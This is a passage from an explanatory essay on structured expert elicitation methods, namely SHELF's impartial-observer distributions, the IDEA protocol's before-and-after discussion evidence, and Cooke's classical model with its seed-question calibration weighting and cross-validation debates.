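After the discussion, the facilitator asks the group to agree on the probabilities that the rational impartial observer would hold after seeing their answers and hearing the debate. The experts aren't asked what they themselves now believe. O'Hagan tells them that the observer wouldn't agree completely with any of them, but would see merit in all their opinions and give more weight to those with better arguments. In his experience, groups have always agreed on the observer's distribution, which he finds perhaps surprising. One likely reason is that nobody has to give up her own opinion.

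The form of the question usually changes too. The facilitator chooses three values of the quantity and asks for the observer's probability that the truth lies above or below each. He puts the outer two where he expects answers of 0.2 to 0.3, and the middle one where he expects about 0.4 or 0.6, because 0.5 would be too easy an answer. If he asked for a median again, the experts might bargain over a figure somewhere between their own. The new format is meant to make them think afresh, which seems at odds with the aim of reading off an existing belief. It also shows the experts the facilitator's numbers, which is avoided in SHELF's private round because the numbers might anchor their answers. O'Hagan thinks this does little harm at this stage, when the experts have already heard many different values.

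In the illness workshop, the group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%. In the private round, four of the five experts had each given at least 0.25, and the fifth had given less. Even if the fifth had said zero, the plain average would have been at least 4 × 0.25/5 = 0.2. The group therefore chose the lowest figure that a plain average could have given, and the actual average was almost certainly higher.

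O'Hagan acknowledges that 0.2 seems small. He says the experts had reasons for keeping it when challenged, but nobody wrote the reasons down. Perhaps the expert with the low figure had the best argument and persuaded the rest. Perhaps the others kept their own views but thought an impartial observer would find that argument the strongest. Or it may have been groupthink, which O'Hagan tells facilitators to suspect when the group ends up more certain than its members' differences would justify and the discussion doesn't explain why. On any of these explanations, 0.2 doesn't represent what the panel believed at lunchtime. A second private round after the discussion would have shown whether the experts had changed their own minds, but SHELF doesn't include one.

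### What the curve adds

The group has now agreed on three probabilities, and the facilitator needs a whole distribution. SHELF's software takes a family of curves, such as the lognormal, and finds the member that minimises the sum of (pᵢ − F(xᵢ))². Here pᵢ is the stated probability that the quantity is below xᵢ, and F(xᵢ) is the probability according to the curve. Most of the families have two adjustable parameters, so they usually can't match three probabilities exactly. In 2014 O'Hagan first fitted a Student-t curve, which is symmetrical and so couldn't match the group's lopsided answers. The final choice was a lognormal curve shifted to start at −2%, so it gave no probability to a fall of more than 2%.

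The lognormal and exponential curves for the dam engineer's failure times differed at the ends, and this can happen even when both curves fit an expert's answers closely. Suppose an engineer is estimating how many months a dam repair will take. Her median is 12, and her quartiles are 8 and 18. A lognormal curve fits these answers exactly, because 12 is one and a half times 8 and 18 is one and a half times 12. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln(1.5)/0.674, or about 0.60. Forty months is then ln(40/12)/0.60, or about 2.0, standard deviations above the median, so the probability of a longer repair is about 2.3%. A gamma curve, another standard lopsided shape, comes very close to the same answers with a shape parameter of 3 and a scale of 4.49:

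| | Lognormal | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of under 8 months | 25% | 26.4% |
| Probability of under 12 months | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of under 18 months | 75% | 76.3% |
| Probability of over 40 months | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 90% quantile | 26 months | 24 months |
| 99% quantile | 49 months | 38 months |

The engineer stated neither figure for a repair of more than 40 months, and one is over three times the other. The software would favour the lognormal because it fits exactly, but the gamma curve is off by at most 1.5 percentage points at the quartiles. Someone who can't say why her median is 12 rather than 13 has no reason to care about a gap that small. *Fitting of distributions to experts’ stated beliefs* describes the same problem. The researchers had three summaries from each expert for each quantity, and more than one curve reasonably matched them. They planned to fit two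 curves, one to the expert's most likely value and lower bound and the other to the most likely value and upper bound, which lets users see how much the results depend on the curve.

SHELF's own safeguard is feedback on the fitted curve. Oakley and colleagues suggest showing the experts its 1%, 10%, 90% and 99% quantiles. The experts should agree that the observer would more or less rule out values beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles, but not values just beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles. If they disagree, they can change their probabilities and the facilitator refits the curve.

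Suppose the facilitator asked the engineer these questions about her own beliefs. If the software had fitted a lognormal curve, he would ask whether she rules out a repair of more than 49 months; if it had fitted a gamma curve, he would ask about more than 38. If she remembers a repair that took 42 months, she will object to the gamma curve, and the feedback will have brought out knowledge the earlier questions missed. If she has never thought about such long repairs, she could sincerely accept whichever curve she saw first. The tail would then be a considered judgement she was willing to endorse, but the software would have supplied it.

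Some of the project's numbers are even further from anything the experts said. The 2014 panel judged the change in illness rates for people under 18, aged 40 to 65, and over 85. For the ages in between, the project could estimate the change by drawing a quadratic curve through those three judgements.

### Whose probability distribution is this?

O'Hagan asks this because he thinks a probability distribution should express some person's beliefs. An average of the experts' distributions does not do this, and a negotiated compromise is hardly better, since it is unclear whether a group has beliefs at all. This is why a SHELF distribution belongs, "at least notionally", to the observer.

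The observer also helps an analyst combine distributions for two quantities. The analyst first needs to know whether someone who held those distributions would change their beliefs about one quantity after learning the other. An average of the experts' distributions doesn't represent any one person's beliefs, so the analyst or client has to decide. In a SHELF workshop, the experts can answer on the observer's behalf, and in 2014 they judged that the changes in the three age groups could be treated as independent.

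The observer is imaginary and has no beliefs, so nobody can have found the observer's beliefs in an expert's head. O'Hagan and Oakley don't claim that anyone has. The observer has, by definition, heard the discussion, so the observer's opinion couldn't have been found before the discussion took place. Oakley and colleagues say that asking for this opinion is different from asking any expert what she thinks, and that it is effectively impossible to identify the correct distribution given what the experts know.

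A panel might still discover a distribution in a weaker sense, just as jurors can find out what the evidence supports without having believed it when they arrived. But the evidence and arguments would then have to support one distribution over all others. O'Hagan asks only what the observer "might reasonably believe", and several distributions could meet that standard.

Someone who wants to know what the experts themselves think can find it in their private answers, which a SHELF record preserves. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends collecting individual beliefs rather than relying solely on consensus methods. For an analyst who needs one distribution for a model, the observer's distribution may be the better choice, even though no one actually holds it. Williams, Wilson and Wilson scored the distributions from a clinical-trial elicitation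 in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and the Sheffield distribution did better than those of the individual experts.

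## What happens in the IDEA protocol, and why do experts change their answers after discussion?

In the IDEA protocol, experts answer alone, discuss the answers as a group and then answer alone again. The second private round, which the Sheffield method lacks, lets an analyst compare each expert's answers before and after the discussion. Most experts change some of their answers, usually for the better. Some had misread the question, some learned a fact or were persuaded by a good argument, and some may have moved towards their colleagues' answers. An expert who misread a question can't have reported her belief about it correctly the first time, but those who changed their answers for the other reasons may have.

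### From Delphi to IDEA

IDEA descends from the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed at Project RAND, an American military research programme. According to doc.surf's *delphi method*, experts estimated the probability, frequency and intensity of possible enemy attacks, other experts commented anonymously, and the rounds continued until a consensus emerged. In a traditional Delphi exercise, the experts never talk to one another directly. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, point out that this makes misunderstandings hard to clear up, and that answers can converge without becoming more accurate. IDEA keeps the private answers and the feedback, but adds discussion among the experts and doesn't aim for consensus.

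Researchers developed the protocol after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run each step.

For the Investigate step, the organisers recruit 10 to 20 people who are as varied as possible and send them the questions. Each expert has about two weeks to research the questions and answer privately, and can read anything and consult anyone outside the group. The guide recommends holding back background data until the discussion so that experts begin with their own reasoning, whereas a Sheffield panel studies a shared dossier before anyone gives a number. IDEA's first answers are therefore probably closer to what the experts believed beforehand, although two weeks of research gives them plenty of time to form or change a view.

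In the **Discuss** step, the analyst plots everyone's answers under code names and sends the graphs to the group with the experts' comments. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare evidence and question one another's reasoning by email, by phone or in person.

**Estimate.** Each expert answers again, privately and anonymously.

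In the **Aggregate** step, the analyst combines the second answers by formula. Analysts usually take separate plain averages of the lower limits, the best estimates and the upper limits, though some give more weight to experts with a good record. When experts disagree sharply, the averaged range can leave out every value that any of them considered plausible. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, the averaged range is 45 to 55.

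### The four-part question

For an unknown quantity, the facilitator asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order. Asking for the limits first makes experts think about extreme cases before they settle on a best estimate. The facilitator then asks how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within the range. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues used this format in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* to forecast losses of an aircraft that the Australian military had never flown. Their first question began, "Realistically, what is the lowest plausible estimate for the number of losses". For a single event, such as whether a government will fall, the facilitator asks only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of its probability.

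The standard format doesn't define "best estimate", which could be a median, a mean or a most likely value. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore correctly report different numbers, which is a difficulty for the measurement view. The guide describes the format as helping experts in "constructing and converting their knowledge into quantitative form", which is much closer to the construction view.

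Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the level the analyst wants, the new limits are:

- lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
- upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 10, a best estimate of 20 and a highest value of 40, with 60% confidence, and the analyst wants a 90% range. The straight-line method multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 1.5 = 5 and the upper limit becomes 20 + 20 × 1.5 = 50, though the expert gave neither number. A lognormal curve with its median at 20 and 60% of its probability between 10 and 40 would also match her answers, but its 90% range runs from about 5 to 78. The guide favours the straight-line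 method because it is simple, and reports from experience that other methods make little difference to the graphs or the discussion.

Experts choose their own confidence level, and the analyst then rescales their limits to a different one. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overconfidence. They also tell experts to correct the rescaled limits in the second round if the new numbers don't reflect their beliefs, so some of the changes between rounds may be experts undoing the rescaling.

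This probably happened in the aircraft study. When the analysts stretched ranges from, for example, 60% to 90% confidence, some became so wide that they were barely informative. Seven of the nine experts whose answers the researchers analysed then gave narrower ranges for the aircraft questions in the second round. An analyst who saw only the rescaled ranges from both rounds might conclude that discussion had made these experts more confident, but some of them may have been restoring the ranges they originally meant.

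### How far the answers move

The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 76 people with varying expertise 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef. One was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would find per two-minute tow behind a boat at Rib Reef. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups and ran the study by email. Fifty-eight people completed the second round. The true answers to 13 questions became known, but the answer to the one about stranded turtles did not, because the method of recording strandings changed.

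Some participants constructed their first-round answers when asked. The researchers had supplied past data with some questions, and participants' comments suggested that they had fitted a straight line to the data and read off their estimates. The researchers suspected that others had stayed too close to the supplied figures, which is one reason they now recommend withholding such data.

In the second round, 44 of the 58 participants changed at least one best estimate and 45 changed at least one range. But the median participant changed only three best estimates and seven ranges out of 13. The researchers had rescaled all the ranges to 80%, which may be partly why people changed them more often.

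Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. A typical participant's revised best estimates were closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time. The ranges improved less consistently. Of the 45 people who changed theirs, 25 became better calibrated, usually because their ranges contained one more true value, while 12 were no better or worse and eight were worse. The median width of the ranges stayed the same, so people didn't improve simply by widening their ranges.

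After discussion, six of the eight group averages became more accurate and two became less accurate. Four groups' averaged ranges contained one more true value than before, and one group's contained one fewer. The median group's ranges went from containing nine of the 13 true values to ten, which is close to ideal for 80% ranges. However, when a group's average best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

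A large change in a group average can come from one person. The practical guide describes a group whose average answer to the starfish question fell from 10.16 per tow to 0.32, when the true figure was 0.14. Only three people revised their answers. All but one participant had answered 0.50 or less in the first round, so the remaining participant's revision must account for at least 9.3 of the 9.8 drop in the average.

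The aircraft study also included seed questions, whose answers the analysts could check. The nine experts in this analysis were very overconfident at first. On average, their 90% ranges contained the true answer only 36% of the time. After discussion, eight of the nine did better, by a median of 18 percentage points. But the organisers had noticed that some experts might have inverted a ratio, so they asked for counts instead in the second round. Some of the improvement may have come from this easier question.

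Hanea and colleagues analysed forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 IDEA participants answered a total of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Most participants had a better average score after discussion, and they generally gave narrower ranges.

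Neither the tournament nor the reef study had a control group that answered twice without discussion or feedback, so some of the improvement might have come from answering a second time.

### Why they move

Some changes corrected a misunderstanding of the question. One reef participant entered 60 for the starfish density, then wrote to the group to apologise, apparently having confused it with the percentage of coral cover. The corrected answer was 0.6. If this person already had a credence about starfish, the first answer didn't report it, and the second may have. Changes like this fit the measurement view best, though they mean that the first round produced the faulty measurement. In the aircraft study, one question had two equally valid interpretations, so the organisers split it in two. Two experts who had disagreed on it might each have reported their beliefs correctly, but about different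 things.

New evidence also changed people's answers. News of coral bleaching began to appear during the reef study, and estimates of how many reefs would bleach typically rose in the second round. One participant lowered an estimate after checking a map distance and finding that Rib Reef was farther from the town of Innisfail than they had thought. Like the dam engineer who read the case histories, these participants could have reported their beliefs correctly both times, even if their answers changed a lot. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.30, and then learns something three times as likely to be true if the event will happen as if it won't, should move to about 0.56.

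The effect of a better argument is harder to classify. A reef participant told the group that the starfish were moving south but that surveyors had found only 0.05 per tow in 2015, so the number probably wouldn't rise more than tenfold. A colleague who already knew the 2015 figure might still have answered 5 at first. She would learn no new fact from the argument, only what her own knowledge implies. She may have really believed 5, in which case her first answer correctly reported a poorly considered belief. Or she may have had no view and written 5 because the form needed a number, in which case the argument gave her something to build a view from. If her "true" probability is the one she would reach on reflection, as Lindley and colleagues suggested, then 5 was a measurement error. On the measurement view, the same revision can therefore be a new belief or a better report of an old one,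 depending on which belief the elicitation is supposed to measure.

Finally, an expert may change her answer just because her colleagues disagree with her. Here too, her first answer may have correctly reported her belief, and if she still holds that belief, her second answer is the misleading one. IDEA reduces the pressure to conform by keeping the second answer anonymous, but she may still privately defer to the group. If she never had a settled number, the group's average is an obvious choice.

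### How much of the change is conformity?

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found little evidence of groupthink. Participants seemed strongly attached to their first answers and reluctant to change them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show which way people moved when they did change. Their reluctance also doesn't show that they held settled beliefs before the study, since people can become attached to a number they made up two weeks earlier.

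The gains in accuracy don't rule out conformity, because copying the group usually makes a person more accurate. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, for an average of 30, and the true value is 28. If each moves halfway to the average, their answers become 20, 25 and 45. Their errors shrink from 18, 8 and 32 to 8, 3 and 17, although nobody has learned anything about the subject. In the first round of the reef study, the median group average was more accurate than the median individual by 13.5% of the range of individual scores. The people who improved in the second round did so by a median of 11% of that range, so they could have gained about as much by ignoring the discussion and copying the average.

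The group average is more revealing. In the three-person example it stays at 30, because moves towards the average from above and below cancel out. If a group's average gets closer to the truth, the members have probably done more than drift towards one another. Among the six reef groups whose averages improved, the median gain was 4% of the range, smaller than the gains of individuals. In the aircraft study, the 90% ranges from the experts' combined distribution contained 13 of the 14 true values both before and after discussion, even though the individual experts had improved a lot. The experts may have moved towards the group, or they may have corrected errors that had already been cancelling one another out.

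The best evidence against widespread conformity comes from the forecasting tournament. If participants had mainly copied one another, their errors should have become more alike after discussion. Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between forecasts within a group was effectively the same before and after. But the tournament was an online contest that rewarded accuracy, and they caution that the results might not apply to groups whose members want status or have information to protect. An engineer might behave differently, for example, in a workshop with her head of department.

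Participants who posted more comments, and who shared and read more material, had better Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as support for the value of discussion. But they compared different people's overall scores rather than how much each person improved, and the keenest participants may have been better forecasters anyway, so the support is weaker than it looks. Participants' activity had no clear relationship with the width of their ranges. Hanea and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown more confident between rounds from seeing other people's ranges, rather than from the discussion.

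### Telling the causes apart

Asking experts for their reasons would help show why their answers changed. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a version of Delphi in which each expert gives a rationale for her numbers in every round. In the IDEA elicitation reported in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts wrote a rationale for every first estimate. If the rationale changes from "coral cover is about 60%" to "starfish counts are below 1", an analyst can see that the expert had misread the question. Rationales are less useful for detecting conformity, because few people write that they gave in, and some won't realise that they did.

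An experiment could separate the causes better. After the first round, the organisers would randomly assign participants to one of five conditions before they answered again:

- a break, with no new information;
- a clearer version of the question;
- their colleagues' numbers, without any reasons;
- their colleagues' evidence and arguments, without any numbers;
- the full IDEA discussion.

The first group would show how much people change their answers just from being asked twice. Any extra change in the second group would be due to misreading, and comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether numbers or reasons have more effect. To separate evidence from argument, the organisers could give some people only new facts and others only arguments from facts they already had. Conformity would still be the hardest to isolate, because it is often sensible to treat a knowledgeable colleague's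 number as evidence. A stricter test would show people a made-up average and tell them afterwards that it was made up. How far they moved towards it would measure how much they defer to a group, though even then someone who thought the figure was real might have been deferring sensibly.

Even this experiment wouldn't show whether the experts' first answers matched their prior credences. To find out, the organisers would also need a rough estimate from each expert before any preparation began, as with SHELF.

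### Why accuracy doesn't show recovery

Decision-makers should usually prefer the second-round answers, which were more accurate in all three studies. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) also reports that IDEA's geopolitical forecasts performed well against other ways of combining opinions. Without control groups, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from answering a second time, but both are part of IDEA, so either gain is a benefit of the procedure.

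But greater accuracy, like good calibration, doesn't show that the procedure recovered a prior credence. A revised answer that is closer to the truth can also be closer to the expert's earlier belief, as may have happened when the reef participant changed 60 starfish to 0.6, or it can be further from it. Suppose an expert's credence in an event before the elicitation was 0.30. She carelessly reports it as 0.40 in the first round, hears a good argument and says 0.70 in the second, and then the event happens. Her Brier score improves from 0.72 to 0.18, even though her second answer is further from her prior credence. Reporting 0.30 would have scored 0.98, worse than either answer.

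## What does Cooke's classical model measure?

Roger Cooke's classical model measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match the facts on questions with known answers. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose probabilities match well. An expert's score doesn't depend on whether she held those probabilities before the elicitation or formed them during it. Analysts therefore can't use the scores to decide between the measurement view and the construction view, but they can use Cooke's method to work with expert probabilities without knowing where they came from.

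### Seed questions

Each expert answers target questions, whose answers the client needs for a decision, and a set of seed questions. For every quantity she gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. In Cooke's original version a facilitator interviews each expert alone, though some analysts now use workshops or video calls. Experts may discuss what the questions mean, but nobody asks them to agree on the answers.

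Good seeds are hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer predictions in the experts' own field that can soon be checked. For example, if the target is the percentage of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, a panel meeting in November 2019 could estimate figures from an official report due that December. Sometimes analysts have to use a neighbouring subject instead. When nobody had data on how a particular parasite affects one species of oyster, they asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

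A seed question shouldn't just test memory. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. Hardly any of the experts can have had a median for that number before they read the question. Some may have already believed that about 2% of raw ground beef carries salmonella, which would imply about 225 samples, but others probably had to work out the rate when asked.

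### Scoring two experts

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If her probabilities are accurate, then in the long run the true answers will fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst finds the proportions s in which they actually fell on N seeds, and calculates

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

r is zero when the observed proportions equal the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds r. This distribution approximates how r would vary by chance if the expert's probabilities were accurate and the seeds were independent. A score near zero means that chance alone would almost never produce such a bad match. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis,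 and the model takes its name from classical hypothesis testing.

Here are two invented experts, with the number of true answers in each interval on ten seeds:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | r | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

A's ranges contained eight of the ten true answers and B's contained four. For A, the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. For B, the sum is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0.

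The highest possible score on ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect match would need half a seed in each outer interval. An expert whose 90% ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of her medians, would score only 0.55, because ranges that contain every answer are probably too wide.

The score also doesn't measure how close the medians are to the true values. Hanea and Nane compare an expert like A with one who gave the same answers except that four of his medians were exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so his proportions become (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and his score drops to 0.39. They conclude that small differences between scores mean little and that scores above about 0.05 may count as good.

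An expert could avoid most misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards concentrated distributions. The analyst takes a range that covers every expert's answers plus a margin, usually 10% at each end, and spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of her four intervals. If uᵢ is the fraction of the whole range that lies in interval i, her information score for that question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/uᵢ). For a percentage that could lie from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, even though they span 60 points, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

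An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. If her calibration score is below a cut-off, her weight is zero. Suppose A's information score on the seeds averages 0.55 and B's averages 1.15. Their products of calibration and information are about 0.456 and 0.002, so B gets less than half a percent of the weight even though his answers are twice as informative. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information. Any cut-off between A's calibration score and B's gives B no weight.

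Now suppose the target is the percentage of old clay-cored dams with a serious leak that failed within a day. The two experts disagree sharply:

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Expert B | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Plain average of their distributions | 22 | 64 | 89 |
| Cooke's weights, without a cut-off | 20 | 40 | 63 |

The plain average gives a probability of 0.50 that more than 60% of these dams failed within a day, while Cooke's weights give about 0.05. Both calculations use the same judgments about dams from the two experts. The difference comes from how the experts answered ten questions about other things.

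### Accurate probabilities and accurate reports

Lindley and colleagues would adjust an expert's answers to bring them closer to her "true" probabilities, whereas Cooke leaves the answers unchanged and changes only the weight they receive. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", which they say misled engineers and scientists by suggesting that analysts adjust experts' judgements as they would adjust an instrument.

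Like any test of calibration, the seed questions test an expert's answers against the true values, not against her earlier beliefs. If B sincerely believed his ten ranges, he could have raised his score by misreporting them as much wider, because wider ranges would have missed fewer answers.

This is consistent with the model rewarding honesty, which is one of its selling points. Cooke and Goossens explain that the cut-off makes the weight a proper score in the long run, meaning that an expert maximises her expected weight by stating what she believes. B wouldn't have expected to gain from wider ranges, because he thought his own were right. The incentive requires experts to have beliefs by the time they answer, but they can have formed them only a minute earlier.

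The classical model uses experts' probabilities as stated, which is why Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, rejects the Brier score for evaluating them. He imagines two weather forecasters who each give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, the share of rainy days in each group matches the forecast. For the second, it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated, yet his average Brier score is better (0.165 against 0.335, where lower is better) because he separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. Someone planning a picnic would be better off with the second forecaster, so Cooke's preference for calibration depends on what the client wants to do with the probabilities.

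Experts differ consistently in how well they score. Cooke and colleagues took 49 panels and, for each seed question, randomly redistributed the answers among the panel's members, repeating this 1,000 times per panel. If the differences between experts were luck, the experts' real average calibration score would be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled versions in only two or three panels, but it was in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that differences between experts might be pure luck in about a fifth of the panels.

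Something in the experts is clearly stable, but this doesn't favour the measurement view, because a steady habit of giving wide ranges would produce the same pattern whether the expert was reporting beliefs or building them. The scores also don't require a human mind. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to groups of language models, and the weights help most when some of the models are unreliable.

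### Rational consensus

In the dam example, neither expert believes the weighted distribution, although it is very close to A's. Sometimes one expert gets all the weight. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies completed between 2006 and 2015, and in 12 of them the weighted combination had the same scores as the best single expert. The output can therefore be a distribution that an expert stated, but the analyst chose it because of that expert's record on the seed questions, and the expert may have made it up during the elicitation.

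Cooke is content with this because he wants what he calls a rational consensus, rather than a record of what anyone believes. In a rational consensus, the experts agree on a method before they know the result and then accept the result for the purpose at hand, but they don't have to adopt it as their own degree of belief. Cooke and Goossens distinguish this aim from a census, which would survey opinion across a field, and from a political consensus, which would give each interest group its share of the weight.

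The method has to meet four conditions:

- other people can check the data and reproduce the result;
- the experts' answers face a test against facts;
- the scoring encourages experts to say what they think and doesn't bias the result;
- nobody judges the experts before seeing how they perform.

An expert who wants to withdraw afterwards must show that the method broke one of these conditions or propose another that it fails to meet.

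In *Building on Foundations*, Nane and Hanea (2021) interviewed Cooke about this idea, and he says that experts "construct their rational consensus". He argues that Savage's theory of rational choice isn't strict enough for science, because it allows any coherent set of probabilities, however badly they fit the facts. The test on seed questions is meant to supply the missing restriction.

Cooke also answers O'Hagan's question about whose probability distribution results. He says it is the personal probability of any rational agent whose probabilities agree with the consensus. This is true but barely informative, since any coherent distribution belongs in that sense to whoever holds it. A better answer available to him is that a regulator needn't care who holds a distribution if the method that produced it has done well in tests.

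The argument about the burden of proof is less convincing. The four conditions don't obviously rule out a plain average, which anyone can reproduce and an analyst can test on the same seed questions. An expert could therefore accept all four and still prefer the average, so the case for Cooke's weights rests on whether they perform better.

### Do the weights improve predictions?

Cooke and his colleagues have made this unusually easy to check, because other researchers can use their Delft database. The database, which Cooke and Goossens describe, originally covered 45 panels on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes and dams. It contains about 67,000 probability distributions from 521 experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that Cooke's method outscored plain averaging in 44 of the 45 cases. It also gives the obvious objection that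 the researchers used the same seeds and scoring formula to set the weights and to judge the results.

Cross-validation addresses the first half of that objection. Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and tested the combined distribution on the rest. For a study with ten seeds, they averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing eight. The weighted combination outperformed the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seeds, and the weighted combination did better in 42 of them.

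The second half of the objection still applies, because "beat" here means a higher product of calibration and information. On seed questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 for the weighted combinations and 0.54 for the plain averages. The weighted combinations had the higher product because they were more concentrated. In the 33-study analysis, their information scores were about double those of the plain averages, which Cooke and colleagues say roughly means a 90% range half as wide.

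That is often a good trade. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so neither method looks bad. But two test seeds can reveal only gross errors, so ranges half as wide might be somewhat too narrow without anyone noticing. A client who mainly fears surprises, such as someone planning an evacuation below a dam, could reasonably choose the plain average.

There is some evidence that the weights also improve single best guesses, which the model doesn't score. Colson and Cooke report that when Justin Eggstaff and colleagues analyzed 75 million predictions, the median of the weighted combination was closer to the truth than the median of the plain average 74% of the time. The predictions come from splitting the seeds of 62 studies in every possible way, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Still, it is reassuring that the weights help on a measure they weren't designed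 for.

The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of using 13 seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of them received none in some versions and all of it in others. So the choice of which three seeds to leave out could decide whose distribution the client received. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but can't show that a particular combination is reliable.

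The weighted combination outscores the plain average by more when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. Its score was typically 2.1 times the plain average's in panels where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times in other panels.

### Disputes about the seeds

The statistician Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights work on seeds that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing one. Cooke's method beat equal weighting in only nine of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be due to chance.

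Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads, another gives it 0.2, and it lands heads in five of ten tosses. The experts have done equally well, so they should get equal weight and the combined probability should be 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The combined probability of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, leaving 0.32 for the removed tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, it also gets a probability of 0.32. Over all ten tosses, the method's predictions multiply to only (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.01, of what they would be with equal weights.

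The bias is real, because removing a seed raises the weight of whoever did badly on it. But the coin example shows the bias most clearly because its two experts are equally good and weighting them can't help, so we can't use it to tell how much the bias mattered in Clemen's 14 studies. Cooke warns that some bias remains whenever most of the seeds are used to set the weights. That would include the 80% splits, which makes the later victories a little more impressive.

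Other critics think ten seeds are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke's simulations support part of their case. He considers a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. On ten seeds, this expert has only a 54% chance of scoring below the 0.05 threshold, and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague.

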